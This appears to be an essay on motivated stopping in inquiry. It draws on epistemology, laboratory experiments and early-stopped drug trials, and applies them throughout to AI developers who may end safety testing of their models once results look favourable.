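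A developer could treat its safety tests the same way. Suppose it tests a model on ten kinds of harmful request and runs a second round only for the kinds on which the model did badly. Its confidence about each kind may fit the results perfectly. But the second round can correct only false alarms, because the developer doesn't retest the kinds where the first round missed a dangerous weakness.

### Norms on gathering evidence

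Flores and Woodard argue that epistemic norms cover the search as well as the belief. Their argument has two premises:

1. If people have a legitimate practice of criticising each other epistemically for how they do something, there is reason to think that epistemic norms apply to it.
2. People have such a practice for gathering evidence.

Some philosophers recognise epistemic criticism mainly by its effect on trust. Someone who learns that a friend has lied may blame the friend morally without thinking that the friend forms beliefs badly, but someone who learns that a friend gets all their facts from one poor source will rely less on what the friend believes. Such criticism is legitimate only if the practice helps people reach true beliefs or other epistemic goods, which excludes a habit of distrusting women's testimony, for example.

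In one case, Claire takes all her nutrition advice from a single website that promotes fads. In another, Gabe repeats a job statistic from an old magazine in his therapist's office. The case closest to motivated stopping is "Likeable Levi", borrowed from the philosopher Hughes. Levi fears that his teammates dislike him, and he unconsciously looks for evidence that they like him and avoids evidence that they don't.

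An evidentialist can reply that Gabe ignored evidence he already had, since everyone knows that magazines in waiting rooms are old. Flores and Woodard answer that someone who has relied on a single source for years may have no evidence that anything is missing, and can still be criticised. They also consider the objection that their argument proves too much, because it might imply an epistemic norm about eating breakfast if Hank does calculations on an empty stomach. They reject this implication because Hank would be criticised for failing to double-check his work.

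The argument makes a good case that listeners should trust Levi less. It is less clear that it establishes a separate norm, because an evidentialist can also treat a bad search as evidence that the searcher is unreliable. The account also doesn't specify how many teammates Levi would have to ask. Flores and Woodard suggest that these duties may be imperfect, meaning that people can fulfil them in many ways and at their own discretion.

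Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, describes a conflict between norms of belief and norms of inquiry ("zetetic" means relating to inquiry). She imagines having to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in New York. She stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour and counts, ignoring the street around her and everything she could work out from what she already knows. Familiar norms of belief permit her to believe anything for which she has excellent evidence. But a plausible norm of inquiry requires anyone who wants to answer a question to do what is necessary to answer it. For that hour, this includes not forming most of the beliefs her evidence supports, so the norm of inquiry forbids beliefs that the norms of belief permit.

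An inquiry can end too early even when the resulting belief fits the evidence. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's harm rate is under 1%, and the model gives 100 harmless answers in a row. This doesn't settle the question, because a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would do the same 37% of the time. The developer can reasonably become somewhat more confident that the rate is under 1%, but if it stops there, it hasn't done the testing needed to answer its own question.

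However, Friedman's norm applies only to people who want the answer, so a developer that wants a pass but has no wish to know the harm rate does not break it by stopping. Flores and Woodard's account does cover such a developer, because it holds people responsible for poor searches whether or not they care about the topic. That makes it more useful for safety testing, where a lack of interest in bad news is part of the problem.

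### Whether anyone can knowingly bias a search

Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that the worry is partly misplaced, because people cannot intentionally bias their own inquiries while keeping their eyes open. He defines bias as an expected change in support. Write P(*H*) for the support that the evidence gives to hypothesis *H* before the inquiry, and *E*ₖ for the inquiry's *k*-th possible result. Measured in probabilities, the expected change is

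Σₖ P(*E*ₖ) × [P(*H* | *E*ₖ) − P(*H*)].

An inquiry is biased towards *H* if the expected change in the probability of *H* is positive, biased against *H* if it is negative, and unbiased if it is zero. For a Bayesian who knows how the test works, the expected change is always zero, because the probabilities after each result, weighted by the chance of that result, average to the probability beforehand.

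This seems to conflict with common experience. Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow answers with the example of a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The case sounds strong, but the juror knew that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts, so a case of the expected strength is no reason to convict. Likewise, someone who opens a creationist book already expects it to contain facts awkward for evolution. If those facts are weaker than expected, the book is evidence *for* evolution.

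The same holds for a developer that chooses an easy test. Suppose the developer initially thinks its model is 60% likely to be safe, and safe models pass every test. An easy test catches 10% of unsafe models and a hard one catches 90%.

| Test | Chance of a clean result | Probability "safe" after a clean result | Expected change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 62.5% | 0.96 × 2.5 − 0.04 × 60 = 0 |
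| Hard | 64% | 93.75% | 0.64 × 33.75 − 0.36 × 60 = 0 |

The easy test almost always gives good news, but the news is worth very little to anyone who knows that the test was easy.

Salow sets aside strategies in which people exploit their own irrationality, such as printing the case against a claim in Comic Sans, or arrange to forget how they obtained the evidence. His argument also assumes that people can always tell what evidence they have, which some philosophers deny. On their view, a person who sees a red wall has conclusive evidence that it is red, while a person fooled by red light on a white wall has no evidence either way. Someone who wants to believe they are popular could then ask a well-informed friend to paint a white wall red if they are, and to shine a red light on it if they are not. Looking at the wall could give them evidence that they are popular, but never evidence that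 they are not. Salow finds this absurd and rejects the view for that reason, but a philosopher who keeps the view has to accept that open-eyed bias is possible.

Stopping a test once the results look favourable does not guarantee evidence for the favoured hypothesis. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and an inquirer tosses it until heads outnumber tails. This is bound to happen eventually, but Salow points out that 50 heads and 49 tails is better evidence for a fair coin than for a biased one. If the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, stopping after one toss favours bias by only 1.2 to 1, and stopping after more than nine tosses favours fairness. Under this rule, a fair coin produces some evidence of bias about 75% of the time, but that evidence is never stronger than 1.2 to 1.

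### Stopping at 0.9

Salow, citing Kelly's 2002 paper, concedes that an inquiry can be unbiased by this definition and still serve the inquirer's wishes. Suppose someone cares only about having support of at least 0.9 for a welcome belief, and not about how far above or below 0.9 it is. They can keep inquiring until support first exceeds 0.9 and then stop.

A developer that stops testing once it is 90% confident that its model is safe is using the strategy of Brocas and Carrillo's "leader" on itself. If it starts at 60% and the evidence arrives in small steps, it will reach 90% about two-thirds of the time and otherwise continue until it is practically certain that the model is unsafe. The expected change in its confidence is ⅔ × 30 − ⅓ × 60 = 0 percentage points, so the inquiry is unbiased, even though one in six unsafe models passes.

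The developer's 90% confidence that a model is safe is still accurate in one sense, because a tenth of the models it passes this way are unsafe. The developer's wish affected only the choice to stop at 90%. Whether that choice was wrong depends on the losses from releasing an unsafe model, which Salow's definition leaves out.

### When the believer does not know about the selection

Salow's argument applies only to people who know how they or others selected the evidence, so an inquiry that is unbiased for its designer can still be heavily biased for its audience. Suppose the developer runs the easy test, and a customer who also starts at 60% assumes that it ran the hard one. The customer has a 96% chance of hearing about a clean result and becoming 93.75% confident that the model is safe. The developer can foresee that the customer's confidence will rise, on average, from 60% to 90%.

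Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, considers someone in the customer's position, whose information about a man named Leopold all comes from a person who passes on only what makes him look bad. If the listener has no reason to suspect this, their low opinion of Leopold is reasonable. It stops being reasonable if they learn about the filtering and do not adjust. Kelly finds the case harder to judge when believers unknowingly filter the evidence through their own behaviour.

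A company can lose track of how its test results were selected without anyone deceiving anyone. One team drops a test because it seems badly designed, another shortens a run, and the manager who signs the release sees only the remaining results. No single person knows enough to discount them properly. An individual can also lose track by forgetting. Salow remarks that fishing for compliments would be pointless if people remembered how hard they had fished and how often they had failed. He adds that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, even when they know about it.

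### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

People can also bias an inquiry by examining unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Kelly starts from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies on deterrence and ended up further apart. Both groups read the studies that contradicted their views more critically, rather than ignoring them, and often found real faults.

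Kelly contrasts this with dogmatism, using a character from Plato. Cebes believes that human souls are not immortal, and Socrates offers him an argument that they are. Cebes is a dogmatist if he reasons that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false. But if his disbelief makes him read the argument so closely that he finds a real equivocation, he is entitled to reject it. The equivocation is as good a reason as it would be if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

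One objection is that the order of the evidence should not matter. A person who happens to read the pro-deterrence studies first will search the others for faults, while a person who starts with the others will search the pro-deterrence studies. Kelly replies that the two readers no longer have the same total evidence, because they have found different faults and alternative explanations. Scientists also scrutinize results that conflict with accepted theory more than results that fit it, and he does not think this unreasonable. But he accepts that the practice leaves a person with a skewed sample of the available criticisms. Anyone who knows this should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it.

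Fatollahi (2022), in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*, goes further, arguing that practical rationality can require people both to scrutinize evidence unequally and to close an inquiry. People cannot check everything, so they should spend more effort on evidence that would change their beliefs more if it were genuine. The table shows the effect of two results of equal strength, each three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

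| Probability "safe" beforehand | After a result that favours "safe" | After a result that favours "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 75% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97.1% |

If a person is 90% confident in a belief, the unwelcome result would lower that confidence by 15 points and the welcome one would raise it by 6.4, so the unwelcome result deserves closer scrutiny. At 99% confidence, neither result would change the belief much, and Fatollahi thinks the person may set both aside.

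The defence applies only if the person holds evidence on both sides to the same standards and varies only the effort they put into the inquiry. They may not close an inquiry on very limited evidence, and they must reopen it when strong evidence arrives. When their beliefs seriously affect other people, they should also look for evidence even if they expect it to change those beliefs little. Fatollahi adds this last condition in reply to a reviewer, who pointed out that Europeans had kept racist beliefs about colonised peoples partly by not asking for more information.

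The last condition matters a great deal for safety testing, because a result that hardly changes a developer's belief can reverse its decision. If releasing an unsafe model means a loss of 500 units and withholding a safe one means a loss of 10, the developer should release the model when it is 99% confident that the model is safe, but withhold it at 97.1%.

Fatollahi also argues that unequal scrutiny is less one-sided than it looks, because a failed attempt to explain away a bad result counts against the belief. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory looked for an undiscovered planet and found Neptune, which became some of the best evidence for the theory. If they had searched hard and found nothing, the case against the theory would have grown stronger. This is reasonable for a science that can wait decades. But Fatollahi concedes that both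 practices favour existing beliefs in the short run, and that is usually when a developer has to decide on release.

### Stopping rules for people with limited time

Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, follows the social scientist Herbert Simon in asking how people with limited abilities should inquire, instead of starting with what they should believe. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a debate between Thorstad and his critics, summarises his main claims. He argues that fast and frugal heuristics, rules of thumb that use little information, are rational for such people, but only in suitable environments. He also argues that some apparent biases are sensible compromises. For example, people who start from a rough first estimate and adjust it a little at a time may end up slightly wrong, but they save a lot of effort.

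"Take the best" is a heuristic that includes a stopping rule. Exploring Economics, a teaching website, illustrates it with an investor choosing between shares in two firms. The investor checks the most useful signal first, such as whether each firm has financial reserves, and stops as soon as a signal favours one firm. The investor deliberately ignores the remaining evidence, but the rule favours neither firm beforehand, so this is a good example of stopping early without motivated stopping. A developer could use the heuristic to choose the safer of two models, but the result would not show that either was safe enough to release.

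Thorstad disagrees with Flores and Woodard because he denies that inquiry has epistemic norms of its own. He thinks whether to continue an inquiry depends on everything of value at stake, including knowledge. In the Syndicate debate, Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiries have internal standards, since a person can investigate a conspiracy theory well or badly even if doing so is a waste of time. Thorstad replies that such standards may exist without being epistemic or determining what anyone rationally ought to do. Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's view demands too much, because very few inquiries are the best possible use of anyone's time once everybody's welfare counts.

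That demand is a strength in safety testing. The developer that bore only a fifth of the harm could save itself money by releasing at once. On Thorstad's view, it could not defend this by citing its limited budget, because the harm to everyone else would count in full.

### Counterexamples to the proposed criteria

These authors' conditions suggest several ways to tell a justified stop from a biased one. Each of them fails in some cases.

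*The same standards for both sides.* Suppose a model gives 12 harmful answers to 1,000 requests. An automatic scorer catches 9 of them, misses 3, and wrongly flags 5 harmless answers, so it reports a rate of 1.4%. The team reads the 14 flagged answers, removes the 5 mistakes and reports 0.9%. Every correction is right, and the team would have applied the same standard to the other 986 answers, but it didn't read them. If it had, it would have found the 3 missed answers and a rate of 1.2%. Fatollahi's reasoning supports checking the answers scored as harmless once the rate is just under the limit, because a few errors among them would then change the verdict.

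*Equal thresholds for both answers.* Requiring as much confidence for "safe" as for "unsafe" can lead to worse decisions when one error is more harmful than the other. In the worked case, the loss is 100 for releasing an unsafe model and 10 for withholding a safe one. A developer that required 90% confidence for either verdict would release a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe, for an expected loss of 10, compared with 9 for withholding it. It would also keep paying to test a model that was 80% likely to be unsafe, when it would do better to withhold the model at once. Unequal thresholds are therefore not in themselves evidence of bias. They become suspicious when the losses do not explain them, as when a developer needs much less evidence to release a model than to withhold it.

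*Correcting for known selection.* Kelly advises becoming less confident but doesn't say by how much. A customer who learns only that the developer picked a test it expected to pass can't tell whether the test catches 10% of unsafe models or 50%. A clean result should raise the customer's probability that the model is safe from 60% to 62.5% if the test catches 10%, and to 75% if it catches 50%. Flores and Woodard suggest that people may withhold criticism from someone who openly admits to relying on a quick search. Such an admission is honest, but readers can use it only if they also learn what the search left out.

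*Readiness to reopen.* A developer may sincerely intend to reopen its inquiry if strong evidence appears, and still never do so. Suppose it is 99% confident that a released model is safe and then receives five independent reports of trouble, each three times as probable if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. Each report alone would lower that confidence to 97.1%, so the developer dismisses each one, although together they would lower it to 29%. Fatollahi anticipates this danger and advises people who receive evidence slowly or forget it quickly to make more effort to remember what they have discounted. For a developer, this means keeping a log of dismissed warnings and assessing them together.

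## Laboratory experiments on stopping after good news

We can't tell from one good result why a developer stopped testing. Experimenters can isolate the effect of good news by giving some people a welcome result and others an unwelcome one while keeping everything else the same, but it is hard to make the two results equally surprising.

### The strip that never turned green

Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known early experiments of this kind in 1992. Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, quotes psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of them. Ditto and Lopez told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others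 that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from information on cards that they turned over one at a time, stopping when they had reached a firm conclusion. The information was very unfavourable, and participants who disliked the student stopped sooner than those who liked him. Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, report Ditto and Lopez's explanation that people interpret unwelcome information more sceptically, so they need more of it before accepting an unwelcome conclusion.

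A person who didn't care about the result might behave the same way in the strip experiment. Suppose participants think that 5% of people have the deficiency, and that a strip that is going to turn green has a 90% chance of doing so within a minute. After a minute with no change, someone who believes that green means healthy should put the chance of being ill at 34%, because a slow strip is still the more likely explanation. Someone who believes that green means ill should put it at about 0.5%. It makes sense to keep watching in the first case and to stop in the second. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinize information, and beliefs can have this effect even when people don't wish for a particular answer. Fatollahi's defence of unequal scrutiny would cover such people. To show that wishes matter, an experiment has to make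 the welcome and unwelcome answers equally surprising, or compare people who have the wish with people who don't.

### A bonus that might harm a stranger

Chen and Heese made the second kind of comparison. They ran their experiment in Bonn in 2018 with 496 people, 93% of them students. Each participant chose between two options, *x* and *y*. One option took 80 points, worth €4, from another participant, and the other was harmless, but the person choosing didn't know which was which. At the start, they knew only that *x* was harmless for 7 in 20 participants and *y* for the other 13 in 20. For 250 participants, *x* also paid a bonus of 25 points (€1.25), whether or not it did any harm. The other 246 were a control group and received no bonus for either option.

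Before choosing, participants could draw balls from a computerised box, for free and for as long as they liked, with each ball returned after the draw. If *x* was harmless, the box held 60 white balls and 40 black ones. If *y* was harmless, the numbers were reversed. A white ball was therefore good news for anyone who wanted the bonus, just as a harmless answer is good news for a developer that wants to release its model. After every draw, the screen showed the correct Bayesian probability that each option was harmless. This left little room for wishful reading of the evidence, so the experiment mostly isolates the decision to stop.

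In one part of the experiment, everyone had to draw at least one ball. The table shows how many stopped after the first.

| First ball | Probability that *x* is harmless | Stopped at once, no bonus | Stopped at once, bonus for *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (good news) | 45% | 3% | 21% |
| Black (bad news) | 26% | 12% | 7% |

The control group shows the effect of surprise alone. More people in it stopped after a black ball than after a white one, because a black ball confirmed what they expected and left them 74% sure that *y* was harmless. The bonus reversed this pattern. Most of the change came after a white ball, because the difference between 12% and 7% is too small to mean much in a group of this size.

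Chen and Heese then analysed every draw in the experiment, using a statistical model that estimates how readily people stop at each draw if they have not stopped already. People with a bonus stopped at a rate 25% lower than the control group when most of the balls so far had been black, and 15% higher when most had been white. These differences are relative, so if a member of the control group had a 10% chance of stopping at the next draw, a comparable person with a bonus would have a chance of about 7.5% after mostly bad news and 11.5% after mostly good news.

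The statistical evidence for this is fairly good but not overwhelming. The *p*-value is 0.02 for the reduction after bad news and 0.03 for the difference between the two effects. Both come from a model that adjusts for gender, reasoning ability and concern for others. Without that adjustment, the effects shrink to 19% and 7%, and the *p*-values rise to 0.09 and 0.14. Chen and Heese prefer the adjusted model because the simpler one violates an assumption of the method.

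The median number of draws was six with a bonus and five without, which is not a significant difference. Someone who compared only the number of draws would have missed the effect, because the extra draws after bad news offset the missing draws after good news. An auditor who only counts a developer's tests could miss motivated stopping for the same reason.

Chen and Heese explain the pattern by assuming that people want both the money and a clear conscience. After bad news, another draw is attractive whatever the result. A white ball might make the bonus acceptable, and a black one makes the bonus easier to give up because the person becomes surer that *y* spares the other participant. After good news, the person can already take the bonus without much guilt, and another draw could spoil that. This explanation does not require people to misjudge probabilities, and it is close to Salow's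 case of someone who inquires until a welcome belief has just enough support.

The control group's behaviour also counts against the simpler account that people avoid information only to protect their image of themselves as unselfish. On that account, participants with no bonus to feel guilty about would be expected to draw balls until they were certain. Most stopped long before that, even though a hundred draws took only about half a minute.

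### How searching longer can protect others

The bonus made people search selectively, but Chen and Heese found no evidence that it made others worse off. People with a bonus chose the harmful option 32% of the time, compared with 27% in the control group (*p* = 0.17). The bonus may still have caused harm, because with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 3 percentage points fewer harmful choices to 13 points more.

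To separate the effect on searching from the effect on choosing, Chen and Heese simulated people who searched like the control group but chose like the people with a bonus. For each simulated person, they drew a final belief at random from the control group, then a choice that someone with a bonus had made at that belief. The simulated people chose the harmful option 38% of the time. By this estimate, the temptation to take the bonus raised the share of harmful choices by 11 percentage points, and the change in searching lowered it by about 6. The second figure is less certain, because its *p*-value is 0.046 and the simulation assumes that people who stopped at a given belief would have chosen the same way as people whom the experimenters had moved to that belief.

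The wish for a bonus can protect somebody else. Suppose that, without a bonus, a woman stops drawing once she is 80% sure which option is harmless, so she does harm 20% of the time. With a bonus for choosing *x*, she chooses *x* as soon as she is 70% sure that it is harmless. Otherwise she goes on drawing until she is practically certain that *x* is harmful, and then chooses *y*. If she starts out 35% sure that *x* is harmless, she will reach 70% half the time. She is wrong in 30% of those cases, so she does harm only 15% of the time.

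All of the improvement comes from the draws she makes after bad news, when she hopes for the bonus and keeps searching past the point where she would otherwise have stopped. If she settled for being 60% sure of *x*, she would do harm 23% of the time, and the bonus would make things worse. If she would have insisted on being 95% sure without the bonus, it would help others only if she still required at least 87.5% certainty before taking *x*. A safety team that already tests to a high standard therefore has less to gain from motivated continuation.

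She must also act on bad news. Among the 224 people with a bonus who drew at least one ball, 37 chose *x* even though they had seen more black balls than white. In the control group, only 4 of 234 did so. In Chen and Heese's model, anyone who values the bonus more than they dislike doing harm will take it whatever the evidence shows. A developer that keeps testing after bad results but releases the model regardless does not provide this protection.

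### The factory game

People in the Bonn experiment could see the correct probabilities on the screen. In the experiment by Gesiarz and colleagues, participants had to judge the evidence themselves, so what they wanted to be true could affect how they weighed it as well as when they stopped. Online participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and had to say whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each item had a 60% chance of matching the factory. Participants could watch as long as they liked.

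The experimenters told each participant that they had invested in one of the two kinds of factory. Participants gained points whenever they were in that kind of factory and lost points when they were in the other, whatever they answered. They also earned points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one, so a biased answer could only cost them money. The two factories were equally likely in every round, so the unwelcome answer was no more surprising than the welcome one.

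The analysis covered 84 people, each of whom played 80 rounds. They watched fewer items before deciding they were in the welcome factory, and they needed a smaller share of the items to support that conclusion. They mistook an unwelcome factory for a welcome one 31% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. A second study with 92 people gave the same pattern.

The two error rates average about 28%, so without the bias people would probably still have been wrong more than a quarter of the time in either kind of factory. Most of the false reassurance came from deciding on little evidence, and the bias added perhaps 3 percentage points. The error rates imply that participants were right about 71% of the time when they named the welcome factory and about 74% of the time when they named the unwelcome one. Gesiarz and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between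 the two kinds of answer.

The researchers used a drift-diffusion model to find the source of the bias. The model treats a decision as a marker moving between two lines, one for each answer. Each piece of evidence pushes the marker towards one line or the other, and the person answers when it reaches one. If the person wanted a particular answer, the marker could start closer to that answer's line, or drift more strongly towards it as the evidence came in. The best-fitting version of the model included both effects. The shift in starting point was small, about 2% of the distance from the midpoint to the line for the wanted answer, and appeared in 62% of participants. The bias in drift appeared in 87%.

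A bias in the starting point matters less the longer somebody watches, but a bias in drift keeps adding up, so more evidence may not correct it. Gesiarz and colleagues speculate that people may pay more attention to welcome items or remember them for longer, and that people may value a pleasant belief even when it costs them money.

A developer can largely remove this bias in weighing evidence by calculating an e-value or a posterior probability after each batch instead of relying on impressions. But this may not remove the bias in stopping, since the participants in Bonn could see the correct probability after every draw and still stopped sooner when the news was good.

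### When good news has no effect

Good news does not always distort judgement. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) reports experiments with over 1,500 people on subjects such as infant mortality, other people's happiness and the survival of children with leukaemia. Participants first guessed a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random, one always right and the other always wrong. Participants rated how likely it was that the message came from the truthful source. Since they had thought both directions equally likely, the message itself gave them no reason to trust or distrust it.

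Participants rated good and bad news almost equally likely to be true, with good news averaging 0.2 percentage points lower (standard error 0.7). The same method did detect bias on other topics. People thought news 5.3 points more likely to be true if it suited their political party, and 8.5 points more likely if it said they had performed better than they expected. Thaler concludes that people do not distort their reasoning just because a belief would make them happier, and that the belief must also serve some other purpose, such as protecting their self-image or helping them persuade others.

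If this is right, an independent auditor is unlikely to lean towards a pass just because a safe model would be good news for the world. The developer's own team has more reason to, since a pass also reflects well on its work. However, Thaler measured how people judged a single message, not when they stopped collecting evidence, so the result is only indirect evidence about motivated stopping.

Money may not be enough to bias people's reasoning either. Thaler cites a 2020 experiment by Barron that suggests this, though it seems to conflict with the factory game, where participants had only points at stake. Other studies Thaler cites also found limited evidence of motivated reasoning. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues that persuasive information changes everyone's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. If people with opposing wishes respond this similarly, their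 wishes may distort their conclusions more by affecting which information they collect than by affecting how they interpret it.

The effect can also go the other way in the laboratory. David Eil and Justin Rao studied how much people would pay to learn how they ranked in intelligence or attractiveness. Chen and Heese report that people would pay more if they already believed they ranked highly, so those with good news wanted more information than those with bad news. This may be because the answer affected only how people felt about themselves. In the Bonn experiment, a few more white balls could make a tempting choice acceptable, which gave people a reason to continue after bad news. After a bad result, a developer's staff could have both motives. They may want more tests because a better result would allow a release, but fewer because each failure is embarrassing.

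### From individuals to developers

These experiments show that some people stop sooner on a welcome answer than on an unwelcome one, even when evidence is free and the welcome answer is no less surprising. They do not show how large the effect would be in a safety evaluation. The bonus in Bonn was €1.25, and 100 points in the factory game were worth one cent. A release worth a billion dollars is much more tempting, but it could also do much more harm to others and to the developer's reputation, and we cannot tell from the data which would matter more. Chen and Heese's finding on harm is especially hard to extend to such a case, because in their model searching longer protects others only if the reward is smaller than the decision-maker's dislike of causing harm.

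The participants were also students and online workers with a few minutes' practice. Professional testers know more about how a test can mislead, and they may care more about being right. According to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), people motivated to be accurate put in more effort and attend to relevant information more carefully. But participants in the factory game were biased even though they had a financial reason to be accurate. The experiments did not test whether training reduces the bias in stopping.

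None of the experiments studied a group either. In Bonn, the same person drew the balls, decided when to stop and collected the bonus. In a company, one team may run the tests, another may interpret them, and an executive may decide on release. A colleague with nothing to gain could insist on another batch of tests, or several people who all want the launch could reassure one another. The people in Bonn also knew that the person they might harm would never learn what they had drawn. A developer that publishes a full log of its tests may stop differently because others can check it.

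## Early stopping in drug trials and published research

In a large drug trial, the company hopes for a good result but usually cannot see how the patients on its drug compare with the other patients until the trial ends. An outside committee sees the comparison during the trial and advises whether to stop. Medicine therefore has a long record of professionals stopping trials early because of good results, and of what went wrong when a company controlled which results others saw.

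### How a data monitoring committee decides

*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the American drug regulator, the FDA, describes a data monitoring committee as a group of experts who review a trial's data as they accumulate and advise the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) whether to continue, modify or stop it. Some trials have had these committees since the early 1960s, and company-funded trials began to use them widely in the 1990s. American rules require one only for emergency research that enrols patients without their consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

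Before the first look at the data, and ideally before the first patient enrols, the committee agrees to a written charter that sets the schedule of looks, the data the committee will see and the criteria for stopping. At each look, a statistician with no other role in the trial prepares a comparison of the treatment groups. The committee first holds an open session on recruitment and other administrative matters, which the company may attend. It then discusses the comparison in a closed session with only the statistician present. Members check the results against the planned boundaries, weigh side effects against benefits and consider news from related trials. Most often they recommend that the trial continue as designed, and their report to the company may contain only that recommendation.

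A company that has not seen a trial's interim results cannot stop the trial because they are favourable. It can still end the trial for lack of money, but that decision will not depend on the interim results. Members of the monitoring committee should have no financial ties to the company or its direct competitors beyond their fee. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, since someone can want a particular result for reasons other than money. These restrictions can exclude the researchers who know a treatment best, because they have often worked with its maker. The company still makes the final decision on whether to stop, which limits the committee's power.

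### Why benefit needs more proof than harm

Committees usually stop for harm on weaker evidence than they would need to stop for benefit. Suppose a committee is at the third of five planned looks at a trial with two equal groups, and 100 patients have died. A split of 60 deaths to 40 has a *p*-value of about 4.6%. If the 60 deaths are in the drug group, the committee may well recommend stopping. If they are in the placebo group, stopping for benefit under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires a *p*-value below about 0.8%, which means a split of at least 64 to 36.

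A committee that wrongly stops a trial for harm may deprive future patients of a useful drug, but it spares the current ones a treatment that looked dangerous. If it wrongly stops for benefit, doctors may give a useless drug to far more people than the trial enrolled, and nobody will have measured its rarer side effects. Requiring less evidence to stop for harm does produce more false alarms, because repeated looks at the data can turn up a chance excess of deaths as easily as a chance benefit.

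The FDA allows for an exception when a drug seems to be working but a worrying side effect has begun to appear. The committee may then need to continue the trial until it can measure the harm precisely enough to weigh it against the benefit. A committee may also stop a trial for futility, where the main danger is giving up on a drug that works.

### Truncated trials and completed trials

A truncated trial is one that stops before reaching its planned size because interim results look decisive. In 2005 Victor Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. According to a summary in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, the trials recruited 63% of their planned patients on average, and the median trial recorded only 66 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The median reduction in risk was 47%, which is more than most treatments achieve.

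*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared the results of 91 trials stopped early for benefit with those of 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. The reviewers who judged whether two trials were similar enough to compare could not see the results.

The team calculated each trial's relative risk, the risk of the outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in truncated trials was 0.71 times that in completed trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, for example, the truncated ones would typically report a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

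Setting a stopping rule beforehand did not remove the difference. Of the 91 truncated trials, 69 had such a rule, most often O'Brien and Fleming's. Having one had no significant effect once Bassler and colleagues allowed for the number of events, which mattered a great deal. The separate ratios they reported for small, medium and large numbers of events make the problem look worse than it was. Their ratio of 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events matches the average for only the 19 questions, out of 46 in that range, that had ratios below 0.5. The last column below pools every question in each group, using their published results for each one.

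| Outcome events in the truncated trials | Questions | Ratio reported | Ratio with every question included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 46 | 0.37 | about 0.63 |
| 200 to 500 | 12 | 0.65 | about 0.77 |
| More than 500 | 5 | 0.88 | about 0.89 |

The gap still shrinks as events accumulate, but much less steeply than the reported figures suggest.

### The statisticians' objection

Four groups of statisticians and trial researchers replied in letters published together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor objected that whether a trial counts as truncated depends on its own results. They compared the analysis to a drug trial in which someone waits to see which patients do well and then assigns those patients to the treatment group.

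The developer's safety test shows why they had a point. Suppose many developers each test a model with a true harm rate of 0.5%, using the earlier plan with three looks, which allows a pass after 380 requests with no harmful answers. About 15% of them will see no harmful answers by then and stop. The other 85% will average 0.59% harmful answers at that point. The two groups differ only by luck, and the average over all the tests is exactly 0.5%, but a reviewer who compared the groups would conclude that early stopping had made the models look safer.

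Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results. They wrote that estimates have negligible bias when averaged over all the trials that follow a valid stopping rule, and that leaving the truncated trials out of a review would introduce bias. When only one trial exists, however, they recommended shrinking its estimate towards the effects usually seen in medicine, whether or not the trial stopped early.

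Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming agreed that trials stopped early tend to overestimate benefits, and pointed out that researchers too rarely use the available methods for adjusting the estimates. Their main objection was to treating a modest overestimate as a reason not to stop. If a treatment clearly saves lives, continuing the trial means assigning more patients to the inferior treatment just to measure the difference more exactly.

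Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney of the National Cancer Institute gave the example of a trial of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, which stopped enrolling after 90 evaluable patients. Five years later, 26% of those who had received both treatments were alive, compared with none of those who had received radiotherapy alone. They also found that the review had poorly matched trials of the drug trastuzumab after breast cancer surgery with three completed trials, two of which had enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread.

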